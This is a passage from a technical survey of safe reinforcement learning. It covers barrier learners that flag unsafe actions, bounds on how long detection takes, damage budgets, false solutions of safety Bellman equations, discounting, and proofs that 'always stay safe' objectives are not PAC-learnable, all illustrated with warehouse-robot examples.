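To prove it, Castellano and colleagues compare the learner with a slower one that is given the layers and can flag pairs in a layer only after flagging every pair in the layers before it. Both learners receive the same random draws and ignore draws of pairs they have already flagged. Since the slower learner follows the same update under an extra restriction, it never has a flag that the ordinary learner lacks. It therefore needs at least as many queries, so an upper bound on its time is also an upper bound on T.

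The slower learner's work on one layer is a slot-machine problem. The pairs it has not yet flagged are the machines, and the unsafe pairs in the current layer are the ones it has to find. Each query of such a pair produces a flag with probability at least p_min, because the pair can cause damage or lead to a state that the learner has already flagged. By the bandit theorem, a layer with m pairs takes at most

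(SA/p_min) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

queries on average. Adding these bounds over L + 1 layers, and replacing each harmonic sum with ln(SA + 1), gives the theorem.

That replacement relies on the same incorrect inequality as the bandit proof, but the resulting bound still holds here if L is at least 1. At least two layers then share the SA pairs, so each harmonic sum has few enough terms to keep the total below (L + 1) ln(SA + 1). In the example, four layers share 20 pairs. The total is largest when the layers are as equal as possible, with 6, 6, 4 and 4 pairs, which gives a bound of about 1,810 queries before the replacement. Another version of the paper keeps the harmonic sum for all SA pairs, which gives a bound of about 2,880 queries.

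An unlucky run can take longer than the average, so Castellano and colleagues add a bound that holds with high probability. They use a result from Janson's *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables* (2017). The total of several independent waiting times, each ending with a fixed probability at every trial, reaches λ times its mean with probability at most e^(1−λ). For a 5% risk, λ is 1 + ln 20, or about 4. The table is therefore complete within about 9,730 queries with at least 95% probability.

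Castellano and colleagues describe T as a sum of such waiting times. These waits are not independent, because the chance of a new flag depends on which pairs the learner has already found. But T is no larger than a sum of independent waits with the worst-case probabilities, so the bound still holds. The figure of 9,730 is very cautious. Janson gives a sharper inequality that uses the smallest success probability. Applied to the layer-by-layer sum, it shows that about 3,500 queries are enough for the same confidence.

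### Two repairs to the theorem

The definition of layers above differs slightly from that of Castellano and colleagues, in which a state belongs to a later layer only if each of its actions can lead to an earlier layer. Their definition leaves out unsafe states where some actions can cause immediate damage and others delayed damage.

Suppose a junction has two actions. One can cause damage at once but otherwise takes the robot to a parking bay, and the other leads to the bend. The junction is unsafe, but it is not in layer 1, because the second action causes no immediate damage. It is not in layer 2 either, because the first action never leads to the bend. States that lead only to the junction or the parking bay are not in any layer either, so L stays at 1 however long the chain of states before the junction.

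The bound can fail in such a case. One example has 20 states with two actions each: the bend, the junction, the parking bay and a chain of 17 states before the junction. Every action in the chain moves the robot one state closer to the junction with probability p_min and otherwise takes it to the parking bay. The learner has to flag the chain one state at a time, which takes 493/p_min queries on average, not counting the bend and the junction. With L = 1, the printed formula gives only 297/p_min. Under the definition used above, each state in the chain is a separate layer, and the proof works.

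The floor p_min must also cover the probability of damage. The theorem defines it only for next-state probabilities, but the proof applies it to damage too. On the ramp, each action always leads to the same next state, so p_min is 1 under the theorem's definition. With L = 2 and four pairs, the formula then gives about 19 queries, while the true average is 4,005. Including damage lowers p_min to 0.001 and raises the bound to about 19,300. The theorem's definition is enough if damage always shows in the next state, as in *Assured RL*, where damage takes the learner to a special terminal state.

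### A completion time that the learner cannot see

Any finite MDP has a positive p_min, since a finite set of positive numbers has a smallest member. The detection theorem therefore requires no advance knowledge of the environment. The learner follows the same steps whatever p_min is, and the expected value of T is finite.

However, neither the learner nor the engineers can recognize T when it arrives, because T is the time at which the table equals B*, and B* is what the learner is trying to find. On the ramp, there is a 37% chance that the axle has not snapped after 4,000 queries. In that case, the table contains only zeros, as it would if the bend were harmless.

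The high-probability bound doesn't solve this problem by itself, because computing 9,730 requires both p_min and L. L is easier to handle because there cannot be more layers than states. The engineers can therefore replace L + 1 with S, which raises the figure to about 24,300. But the size of the MDP doesn't limit how small p_min can be.

### What changes without free queries

The theorem also needs free queries, so its bound makes no allowance for the journey to the pair that the learner wants to test.

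*Assured RL* uses the same update in ordinary episodes. An episode ends when the learner causes damage or reaches a state with no allowed actions. On the ramp, the robot would descend about 1,000 times before the axle snapped. On the next descent, it would roll into the bend, find no allowed action there and flag the slope. On the following descent, it would flag the descent as soon as it reached the slope. The last two episodes cause no damage only because a reset lifts the robot off the ramp. Without a reset, a robot that reached a state where it had flagged every action would have to take one of them.

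Castellano and colleagues tested this version in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as damage. They trained 1,000 copies each of the barrier learner and ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each state-action pair. Both learned the route in about the same time. The barrier learner's collisions levelled off, while the ordinary learner kept hitting walls.

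The maze was an easy test because each move always had the same result. One collision was enough to flag a pair, so the total number of collisions could not exceed the number of pairs that faced a wall. The ordinary learner was also at a disadvantage because, despite receiving a reward of −∞ for a collision, it still explored at random 10% of the time and could repeat moves that had already caused one. An ordinary learner that excluded such moves would have been a closer comparison. *Assured RL* has no finite-time theorem for the episodic version.

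Liu and colleagues show that when the limit is on expected damage, learning from episodes takes about as much data as learning with free queries. But if no damage is allowed, the learner also has to test a corridor that it reaches only once in a million episodes. A state that the robot can never reach from its starting point will stay at 0 in the table, which is harmless as long as the robot really cannot get there.

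### Exposure

For slot machines, the expected exposure depended only on the failure probabilities of the unsafe machines. For MDPs, Castellano and colleagues prove only that the bound on T also bounds exposure, because the total number of queries includes those of unsafe pairs. In the example with 10 states, this bound allows all 2,440 queries to be of unsafe pairs.

A closer look gives a better bound. Queries of safe pairs never change the table, so they only fill time between the queries that matter. If the learner ignores them, what remains is the same algorithm running on the unsafe pairs alone. The number of unsafe pairs, U, can therefore replace SA in the proof:

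expected exposure ≤ (L + 1) × (U/p_min) × ln(U + 1).

If eight of the 20 pairs are unsafe, the bound falls from about 2,440 to about 700, and adding more safe pairs to the MDP does not raise it.

Delay still increases exposure. On the ramp, the learner queries the fast turn 1,000 times on average before the axle snaps. It also queries the descent and the slope about 1,000 times each, because it has no reason yet to avoid them. The expected exposure is therefore 3,003, about three times that of the fast turn alone. The axle snaps only once, because the learner flags a pair as soon as it causes damage. In general, the number of accidents is at most the number of pairs that can cause damage directly.

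### The cost of finding a good policy

Castellano and colleagues argue that learning what is safe takes far fewer samples than learning what is best. They compare their bound with one from *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which also assumes free queries. The learner in that paper samples every state-action pair equally often, builds an estimated MDP and computes a policy for it. It needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best discounted reward. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

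The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs in both cases, so the two differ mainly in the remaining factor. This factor is (L + 1)/p_min for the barrier and 1/((1−γ)³ε²) for a good policy, which is 100,000 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Smallest probability | Barrier, L = 3: queries per pair | Good policy: queries per pair |
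|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4 million | 100,000 |

By these bounds, learning the barrier takes fewer trials than learning the policy until the smallest probability, p_min, falls below about one in 25,000. The number of trials needed to learn the policy does not depend on p_min, so the claim that safety takes fewer trials to learn is true only when the damage is not too rare.

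To learn about safety and reward together, Castellano and colleagues run Q-learning alongside the barrier and add each pair's barrier entry to its estimated reward. An unsafe pair's estimate then becomes −∞ after finitely many queries on average. The estimates for safe pairs approach the correct values only in the limit, and only if the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

### A robot in a room with an obstacle

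The main experiment uses a simulated robot that moves at half a metre per second through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Every half second it chooses a new heading, but it can only turn gradually. Hitting the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. Castellano and colleagues divided the room into 21 × 21 positions and 8 headings, with 8 possible actions in each state. This gives 3,528 states and 28,224 state-action pairs.

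The robot learned the barrier over two million episodes. Each began in a random state and ended after 100 steps or at the first collision, and at each step the robot chose at random among the actions it had not flagged. The robot could not query any state-action pair at will, but the random starts gave it easy access to every part of the room. Each collision flags a new pair, so there were at most 28,224 collisions.

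The robot then had to drive from one corner to a goal beyond the obstacle. Castellano and colleagues compared a Q-learning agent that already had the barrier with an ordinary one that received a penalty of 100 for a collision. They tested each agent on 100 trips, without random exploration.

| Training episodes on the task | Safe arrivals with the barrier | Safe arrivals with ordinary Q-learning |
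|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| 50,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

The agent with the barrier was also usually faster when both agents reached the goal, even though it kept further from the obstacle. The grid probably explains some of this extra distance. Each cell covers many exact positions, and a collision from any of them flags the action taken as unsafe for the whole cell. The same action may be safe elsewhere in the cell, so the proof that flags are always correct doesn't apply to exact positions.

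The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the barrier. The two million preparatory episodes are 40 times the 50,000 that the ordinary agent received, and they started all over the room, while the task always started in the same corner. The results show that a barrier helps once the robot has one. To show that learning the barrier first reaches this goal faster, the researchers would have had to give the ordinary agent the same two million extra episodes. They could also have counted each agent's collisions from the beginning.

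The preparation makes more sense if the robot has many tasks in the same room. The barrier does not depend on the reward, so the robot can keep the table when the goal moves and only has to learn the new route. If the obstacle moves, the old flags may be wrong, and the update cannot remove them.

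## Allowing limited damage, and equations with false solutions

The barrier bans every action that could lead to damage, however minor. This is too strict if the damage is a paint scrape and the engineers would accept one scrape per delivery. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022) therefore allow each run up to b units of damage, where b is a whole number the engineers choose. The total must almost surely stay within b. They also assume that every run eventually ends, whatever the robot does.

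### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose the robot passes two doorways on its way from the loading bay to the dock. At each doorway it can use a wide door, which is slow and never scrapes it, or a narrow door, which is quick and may scrape it. If b = 1, the best plan is to take the narrow door at the first doorway, and to take the narrow door at the second only if the first didn't scrape the robot.

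A policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this plan, because the robot is in the same state at the second doorway whether or not it has a scrape. If such a policy sometimes used each narrow door, it would sometimes collect two scrapes, so it must never use one of the doors.

Castellano and colleagues show this with an even smaller example. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the robot where it was, while going right ends the run. The best plan is to go left b times and then right. But a policy that goes left with any fixed probability above zero could do so b + 1 times in a row and exceed the damage limit, so the only acceptable policy with fixed probabilities always goes right and earns nothing.

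The remedy is to add the remaining budget k to the state. It starts at b and falls by one with each unit of damage. A new damage signal is 1 only if damage occurs when k is already 0. Total damage stays within b exactly when this signal is never 1, so the problem becomes the zero-damage problem with b + 1 times as many states. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies that depend only on this enlarged state can earn as much as policies that use the whole history.

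### The smallest sufficient budget

The barrier algorithm could run on the enlarged MDP, but it would store redundant information, because an action that is safe with one remaining budget is also safe with any larger one. It is enough to store one number per state-action pair, k\*(s, a), the smallest budget that the robot can be sure not to exceed after taking action a in state s. The robot may take the action if k\*(s, a) is at most its remaining budget. Pairs that are safe in the zero-damage sense have k\* = 0, and k\* is infinite if no budget is enough.

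These numbers satisfy the equation

k\*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ c(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′) ],

where c(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum covers the worst outcome that has any chance of occurring, and the minimum lets the robot choose the most careful action afterwards.

Adding a tunnel to the warehouse shows how the equation works. The robot can scrape on the way into the tunnel and again on the way out to the dock. Every table entry starts at 0, and each sweep applies the right-hand side of the equation to the whole table.

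| State and action | Start | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay, wide door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bay, narrow door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bay, enter tunnel | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tunnel, drive out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second doorway, wide door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second doorway, narrow door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dock, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third sweep changes nothing. With b = 1, the robot must not enter the tunnel, but it may use the narrow door at the bay. If the door scrapes it, its remaining budget is 0 and it may use only the wide door at the second doorway.

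However, adding 1 or 7 to every entry gives another table that satisfies the equation. This is possible because the dock's entry only has to equal itself. With 7 added to every entry, a robot with a budget of 1 would have no permitted action.

The correct table is the smallest solution, and repeated sweeps starting from zero lead to it. If one table is nowhere higher than another, sweeping both tables preserves that order. The zero table is nowhere higher than any solution, so its entries never rise above the correct ones, and Castellano and colleagues prove that they do not settle at lower values. Entries that should be infinite keep rising, but engineers with a budget of b can stop counting at b + 1.

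A ban is therefore reliable as soon as it appears during the sweeps, but an action that is still permitted may turn out to be unsafe. After the first sweep, for example, the tunnel still seemed to need only one unit.

### Learning the budgets

Like the barrier, the sweeps use only which outcomes are possible. Castellano and colleagues assume free queries and sample every pair N times, recording each combination of next state and damage. If the record contains every possible combination, the sweeps give exactly k\*. A combination with probability at least p_min is missing after N queries with probability at most (1 − p_min)^N, and there are at most 2S²A combinations. The record is therefore complete with probability at least 1 − δ if

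N ≥ (1/p_min) × ln(2S²A/δ).

For 10 states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this requires 90 queries per state-action pair, or 1,800 in total. The number does not depend on b, so the same table works for every budget. As with the barrier, p_min must also apply to the probability of damage.

If an outcome is missing from the record, the maximum covers fewer outcomes, so the budgets can be too small but never too large. The bans are still correct, but some may be missing. The engineers again need p_min to choose an N that makes missing bans unlikely.

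The budget also limits damage only for the finished policy. During learning, a narrow door that always scraped the robot would scrape it 90 times. The zero-damage learner could drop a pair at its first accident, but one scrape is not enough to determine how large a budget the pair needs, because another outcome may be worse.

The experiments use the left-or-right example to compare the best policy under a damage budget of b = 5 with the best policy under a limit c on average damage. The first always incurs exactly five units of damage. The second goes left with probability c/(1 + c), and with c = 5 it would exceed five units in 33% of runs. Both policies come from formulas, so the comparison does not test how well a learner finds the budgets.

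### Why the safety equation has several solutions

Most reinforcement learning does not depend on starting from the right table, because the usual Bellman update is a contraction. This means that for some γ below 1, and for any two tables,

largest difference after the update ≤ γ × largest difference before it.

If γ = 0.9 and two tables differ by at most 10, they differ by at most 9 after one update and 8.1 after two. There can be only one solution, because an update would shrink the difference between two solutions, yet it leaves every solution unchanged. Repeated updates converge to this solution from any starting table.

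In the ordinary update, γ is the discount factor. Safety updates have none. Castellano and Min study this for deterministic systems, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Let i(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if not, and let u(s, a) be 1 for an unsafe pair and 0 for a safe one. Then

u(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min over a′ of u(s′, a′).

A pair is unsafe if the robot has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. For a parked robot that can only stay parked, the equation reduces to u = u, so 0 and 1 both satisfy it. Two tables with different values for the parking space will still differ by 1 after any number of updates.

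### What the false solutions look like

No solution marks an unsafe pair as safe, because an entry of 0 requires that the robot has not failed and that the next state also has an action with entry 0, and the same must hold at every later state. Castellano and Min prove that, in every solution except one, the states with at least one permitted action form a region that the robot can stay in forever without failing but cannot enter from outside.

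The exception is the table with 1 everywhere, which they call spurious. It bans every action, including staying parked, yet satisfies the equation exactly.

Other solutions can also be too strict. Suppose a warehouse has two halls with no passage between them. A table that is right about the first hall and bans everything in the second satisfies the equation. The table would no longer satisfy it if a safe passage led from the second hall to the first, because driving through the passage would lead to a permitted action. Castellano and Min describe the safe regions as maximal, but this only means that no outside state leads into them. The first hall alone is maximal in this sense, although the second is equally safe.

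A learner that checks only whether its table satisfies the equation at every state-action pair can therefore settle on a table that bans safe actions. If it checks only the transitions it has recorded, the table may also permit unsafe ones, because a table of zeros fits any record that contains no failure.

In a deterministic system with finitely many pairs, the learner could complete the record by querying each pair once. Castellano and Min allow a continuous range of states, so their learner has to generalise from a sample. It trains a neural network to predict u, and the engineers supply some pairs they already know to be safe. An exact solution that labels even one of these pairs safe cannot be the spurious one, and it must permit some action in every state from which the robot can safely reach that pair. However, the network satisfies the equation only on its data. Castellano and Min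 observed that the known pairs help to stop the network from predicting 1 everywhere, but they did not prove it.

### Balancing a pendulum

The experiment tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to keep from falling past the horizontal. The learner could apply five different torques, and the known safe pairs lay close to the upright position. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. After every 10 runs, the learner relabelled its recorded transitions and retrained the network until its predictions agreed with the labels.

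Over five repetitions, the method had clearly fewer failures in training than a rival with a discount factor of 0.9999. After training, the method's safety rate was perfect according to the paper's text but "almost perfect" according to a caption. The rival was fully safe only with a cautious threshold, which left it fewer actions to choose from.

The training runs started in states known to be safe, which a learner in an unknown environment could not arrange. The competing method's exploration rate fell from 95% to 57% during training. If its random actions ignored its safety estimates, they would explain some of its extra failures.

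### What discounting changes

Discounting restores the single solution. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. It replaces the yes-or-no signal with a margin g(s), which is negative in failure states and positive or zero elsewhere. For a fixed policy, and leaving out the adversarial disturbances that Rao and colleagues also allow, the equation is

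V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[V(s′)] }.

Taking the minimum with g(s) cannot increase the difference between two tables, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so the update is a contraction and has one solution for any given set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities are estimated from data with no snapped axle, the solution describes a warehouse where axles never snap. Rao and colleagues combine this safety value with the reward in a second equation, which has a unique solution if the safety values stay fixed. They do not prove that the two equations together form a contraction, because a small change in the values can switch the policy.

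The equation treats 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at each step. Suppose the margin is 1 until the robot fails and −1 afterwards, and that failure is certain in k steps. The run lasts long enough to reach the failure with probability γ^k, so

V = (1 − γ^k) × 1 + γ^k × (−1) = 1 − 2γ^k.

Once γ^k is below one half, this value is positive and the robot appears safe although it is certain to fail.

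| Discount factor γ | Certain failure appears safe from |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps away |

"Safe" now means that the margin is good enough on average before a random stopping time, and later failures count for less. The pendulum runs lasted only 200 steps, so the competing method probably needed its threshold more because of errors in its neural network than because of discounting.

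Whether discounting makes the set of approved states too small or too large depends on the task. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) require the robot to reach a target without failing on the way. A run that stops early counts as not having arrived, so discounting can only make the set too small. If the task is only to avoid failure, a run that stops early counts as a success, so discounting can make the set too large.

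Bringing γ close to 1 removes this error in deterministic systems, but random outcomes cause another because the equation averages over next states. Suppose the robot makes one fast turn and then parks safely if its axle is intact. The average value after the turn is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998, so the turn appears safe for every γ. The engineers could correct this by making the negative margin more than about 1,000 times as large as the positive one, but they would need to know the failure rate to choose that ratio.

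Rao and colleagues' safety theorem excludes such cases by assuming that actions that can leave the safe region have clearly negative safety values. It also covers only the learned policy, not the actions tried during training. In 11 simulated control tasks, with 1,500 test runs per task, their neural-network version had an average cost of at most 0.03 per run. The highest cost was on a hopping-robot task, where it earned a reward of 3,267. A separate safety filter had no violations on that task but earned a reward of only 1,170.

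An equation can be given a unique solution without changing which states count as safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount because it works backwards from a fixed final step, though its results apply only up to that step. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) keeps an unlimited horizon for deterministic systems by discounting the margin itself, since multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. With the margins above, a robot that is certain to fail in k steps has value −γ^k, which is always negative, while a robot that can stay safe forever has value 0. For γ = 0.9 and a failure 100 steps away, the value is about −0.00003, so even a small error in the learner's estimate can hide the failure.

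## Two environments that no bounded number of samples can tell apart

The barrier algorithm finds every unsafe state-action pair in finite time, but the bound on that time depends on p_min, which engineers do not know in an unknown environment. In their 2021 paper, Alur and colleagues prove that no learner has a PAC guarantee for the requirement "always stay safe", so a cleverer learner would not solve this problem. Their learner only has to find a nearly best policy, which is an easier job than the earlier learners had because it doesn't involve flagging or certifying anything.

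### Two parking bays

Suppose the robot has to spend the rest of time parked in one of two bays. It starts in the left bay, and each minute it can stay there or drive to the right bay, from which it can't return. A loose shelf hangs over one of the bays and drops a box on a robot parked there with probability p per minute. The other bay is safe.

The best policy is to stay in the left bay forever if the shelf is on the right, and to leave at once if it is on the left. Each policy keeps the robot safe with probability one in the warehouse where it is best.

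No policy does well in both warehouses. Let x be the probability that the robot never leaves the left bay as long as no box falls. With the shelf on the right, a robot that leaves will eventually suffer damage, so the robot stays safe with probability x. With the shelf on the left, only a robot that leaves can stay safe, so the probability is at most 1 − x. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both warehouses if ε is below one half, because it would need to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ε in each. A robot that tosses a coin and then either leaves at once or stays forever has a one-half probability of staying safe in each warehouse, and no policy can guarantee more in both.

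### Why 2,001 samples are not enough

After every step, the learner outputs the policy it currently estimates to be best. It may also return the robot, repaired, to the left bay at any time. Suppose its designers promise that, with 90% probability, at most N = 1,000 of the policies it ever outputs will be more than ε worse than the best policy. As in any PAC guarantee, they must fix N without knowing p.

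Alur and colleagues look at the first 2N + 1 = 2,001 outputs.

1. If at most 1,000 of these policies are bad with the shelf on the right, at least 1,001 are good there. All of those are bad with the shelf on the left. No sequence of outputs can therefore keep the promise in both warehouses.
2. Choose p so small that 2,001 steps pass without a falling box at least 90% of the time. This requires (1 − p)^2001 ≥ 0.9, and p = 0.00005 is small enough.
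3. In either warehouse, the learner then keeps its promise and sees no box fall with probability at least 80%, since each of the two fails at most 10% of the time.
4. Until a box falls, the learner sees exactly what it would see in a third warehouse with no loose shelf. In that warehouse, its outputs must therefore keep the promise for a shelf on the right at least 80% of the time, and for a shelf on the left at least 80% of the time. By step 1 these cases never overlap, so their probabilities cannot add up to 160%.

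The promised learner therefore cannot exist. Raising N to a million does not help, because the promise still fails for a box that falls once in 20 million minutes. The designers have to name N first, and for any N they name, some value of p is small enough to make the promise fail.

With a small enough p, the same argument rules out any confidence above 50%, not just 90%. A learner can reach 50% by guessing a bay at the start and keeping that guess.

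The result also holds without the one-way trip to the right bay. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a single safe state and two actions, one of which can lead out of it. The robot can switch actions at every step, but an endless run uses at least one of them infinitely often, so again no policy can be nearly best in both cases.

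### From certain safety to certain damage

The two warehouses can look alike and still need opposite policies because even a tiny risk of damage per minute makes damage certain if the robot is exposed to it forever. A robot under the loose shelf gets through t minutes unharmed with probability (1 − p)^t, which falls to zero as t grows unless p is exactly zero.

| Chance of damage per step | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 1 million steps | Safe for 1 billion steps | Safe forever |
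|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0% |

The best achievable probability of staying safe is 1 if neither bay has a loose shelf and 0 if both do, even if the boxes fall only once in a billion minutes.

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if, whenever a model's error is below some positive threshold, a policy that is best in the model is nearly best in the true environment. They show that safety objectives are not robust. Suppose the robot can stay parked, which is safe, or take an emergency exit, which always ends in a crash. A model with errors of one in a million might give parking a one-in-a-million risk of damage per minute and the exit a one-in-a-million chance of success. In the model, parking forever ends in damage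 with probability one, so the best policy is to take the exit at once, which in the true environment always causes a crash.

Discounted rewards do not have this problem. The simulation lemma shows that a policy that is best in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly best in the real environment. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that no such result holds for the requirement to stay in a good state forever.

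Alur and colleagues show that no fixed translation of "always stay safe" into discounted rewards preserves the best policy for every set of transition probabilities, so an existing PAC learner trained on those rewards may not find the safest policy. For example, suppose the robot earns 1 per safe minute with a discount factor of 0.99. It can park under a shelf that drops a box once in a million minutes, or drive to a perfectly safe bay with a 1% risk of crashing on the way. Parking under the shelf earns about 99.99 and driving away earns about 99, so the learner chooses the shelf. The robot then has a 0% chance of staying safe forever, compared with 99% if it had driven to the bay.

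Long-run average rewards can express the requirement exactly. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it first suffers damage and 0 from then on, its expected long-run average reward equals its probability of never suffering damage. Alur and colleagues therefore conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average rewards either.

### Which requirements are learnable

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies exactly which requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL) have this problem. LTL combines yes-or-no facts about each state with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Every endless run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, and the learner tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

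A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps, H, after which the verdict on every run is final. "No damage in the next 100 steps" is finitary, with H = 100. "Always safe" is not, because a run that has been safe for any number of steps could still become unsafe at the next one. "Eventually reach the dock" is not finitary either, because a robot that has not arrived still might. Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

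Their hard case also consists of two environments. Suppose the robot must reach the dock and has two buttons in front of it. Each press of one button opens the gate to the dock with probability p, and each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which button opens the gate, and the robot doesn't know which environment it is in.

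Until something opens, the learner can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments its guess is wrong at least half the time. After N presses, nothing has opened with probability (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of a bad policy below δ in both environments, the learner therefore needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 presses if p is one in 1,000 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The number required grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no number computed only from the size of the problem, the margin and δ is enough for every p.

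This calculation already assumes that every sample is a press of one of the two buttons. Free queries would save the robot the trip to the buttons but would not make the gate open more often, so the impossibility also holds with free queries.

To extend the result to every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a run that ends in a loop. However many times the loop has repeated, one particular continuation would still reverse the verdict on whether the run satisfies the formula. For "always safe", the loop is safe parking and the reversal is the falling box. If the loop satisfies the formula, they relabel the states of the button environments so that waiting at the buttons and passing through the gate look like the loop, and falling through the trapdoor looks like the reversal. Satisfying the formula is now equivalent to reaching the dock, so the same lower bound on N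 applies. If the loop violates the formula, they swap the roles of the gate and the trapdoor.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms on environments of this kind. In the first, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each value of p, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best and how many samples the algorithm needed to achieve this 90% of the time. The number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell. They describe the growth as exponential, but because they reduced p by a constant factor each time, growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential on that scale.

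### A fixed number of steps

By the other half of the theorem, engineers can avoid this problem by requiring safety only over a fixed number of steps. If an action causes damage with probability p per step, using it for H steps causes damage with probability at most H × p. If p is small enough, the risk over those H steps is negligible, so the learner doesn't need to detect it.

Suppose each shift lasts 1,000 minutes and the engineers accept a policy whose chance of a shift without damage is within one percentage point of the best. In the two-bay warehouse, a leak below 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000, is now harmless for their purposes. To detect a larger leak with 95% probability, the learner needs about

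(H/ε) × ln(1/δ) = 100,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300,000

trials of each bay. The engineers chose every number in this formula, so they can compute it before the robot moves. The ratio ε/H does the work that p_min did in the earlier bounds, but it is a tolerance and need not be true of the warehouse.

The general proof turns any finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem. The learner tracks as much of the run as it needs to evaluate the formula, and receives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run satisfies the formula. Algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist for rewards over a fixed number of steps. For "no damage in H steps", the learner only needs to remember the time and whether damage has occurred.

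The engineers give up quite a lot in return. A 1% chance of damage per shift leaves the robot a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 shifts unharmed. A policy can also send the robot onto the steep ramp in the last minute of a shift, because damage in the next shift doesn't count. Alur and colleagues (2023) point out that a fixed horizon also removes some distinctions. Under one, "return to the charger again and again" and "eventually stay at the charger forever" both mean "be at the charger when time runs out".

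### Objectives that fade with time

The cut-off can also be gradual. Littman and colleagues replace "always" with a requirement that expires with probability e at each step. A robot with a leak probability of p per step then satisfies the requirement with probability of about e/(e + p), which is 99.9% for e = 0.001 and p = 0.000001. As p goes to zero, this probability rises smoothly to 1, without the jump that made the PAC learner fail.

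Discounted temporal logic, which Alur and colleagues study in their 2023 paper, gives the same result for this requirement. A run that is safe for k steps and then suffers damage scores 1 − λ^k, where λ is a discount factor below 1. If damage is unavoidable, the best policy delays it as long as possible. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for discounted formulas. However, the best policy may need unlimited memory if different parts of a formula have different discount factors.

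In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) identify uniform continuity as the property these substitutes share. An objective here is a function that gives every endless run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every margin ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For discounted safety with λ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, H = 4,603 is enough.

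Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. To prove this, Yang and colleagues cut each run off after H steps and score it as if it continued in some standard way, such as repeating one action in one state. The learner then solves the resulting problem, which has a fixed number of steps. If truncation changes no score by more than ε/3 and the learner comes within ε/3 of the best truncated score, its policy is within ε of the best for the original objective. (They print a total error of two such parts where there should be three, which affects only the constants.)

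For "always safe", two runs can agree for any number of steps, yet one scores 1 and the other 0, so the condition fails. An objective that scores only 0 or 1 is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, which connects this theorem to the one from 2021. Outside temporal logic, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Yang and colleagues give an objective that is learnable without meeting it.

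Their guarantee of learnability is also weaker than usual, because they deliberately dropped the requirement that the number of samples grow only polynomially. The general construction treats every possible history as a separate state. With 20 state-action pairs and H = 100, that is about 10^130 states. Specialised algorithms for discounted rewards need far fewer samples than this construction.

### Knowing what can happen

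The engineers can also keep the endless requirement if they know which outcomes are possible. In the two-bay warehouse, a glance at the ceiling would show which bay has the loose shelf. The robot would then need no trials, because it doesn't need to know how often boxes fall.

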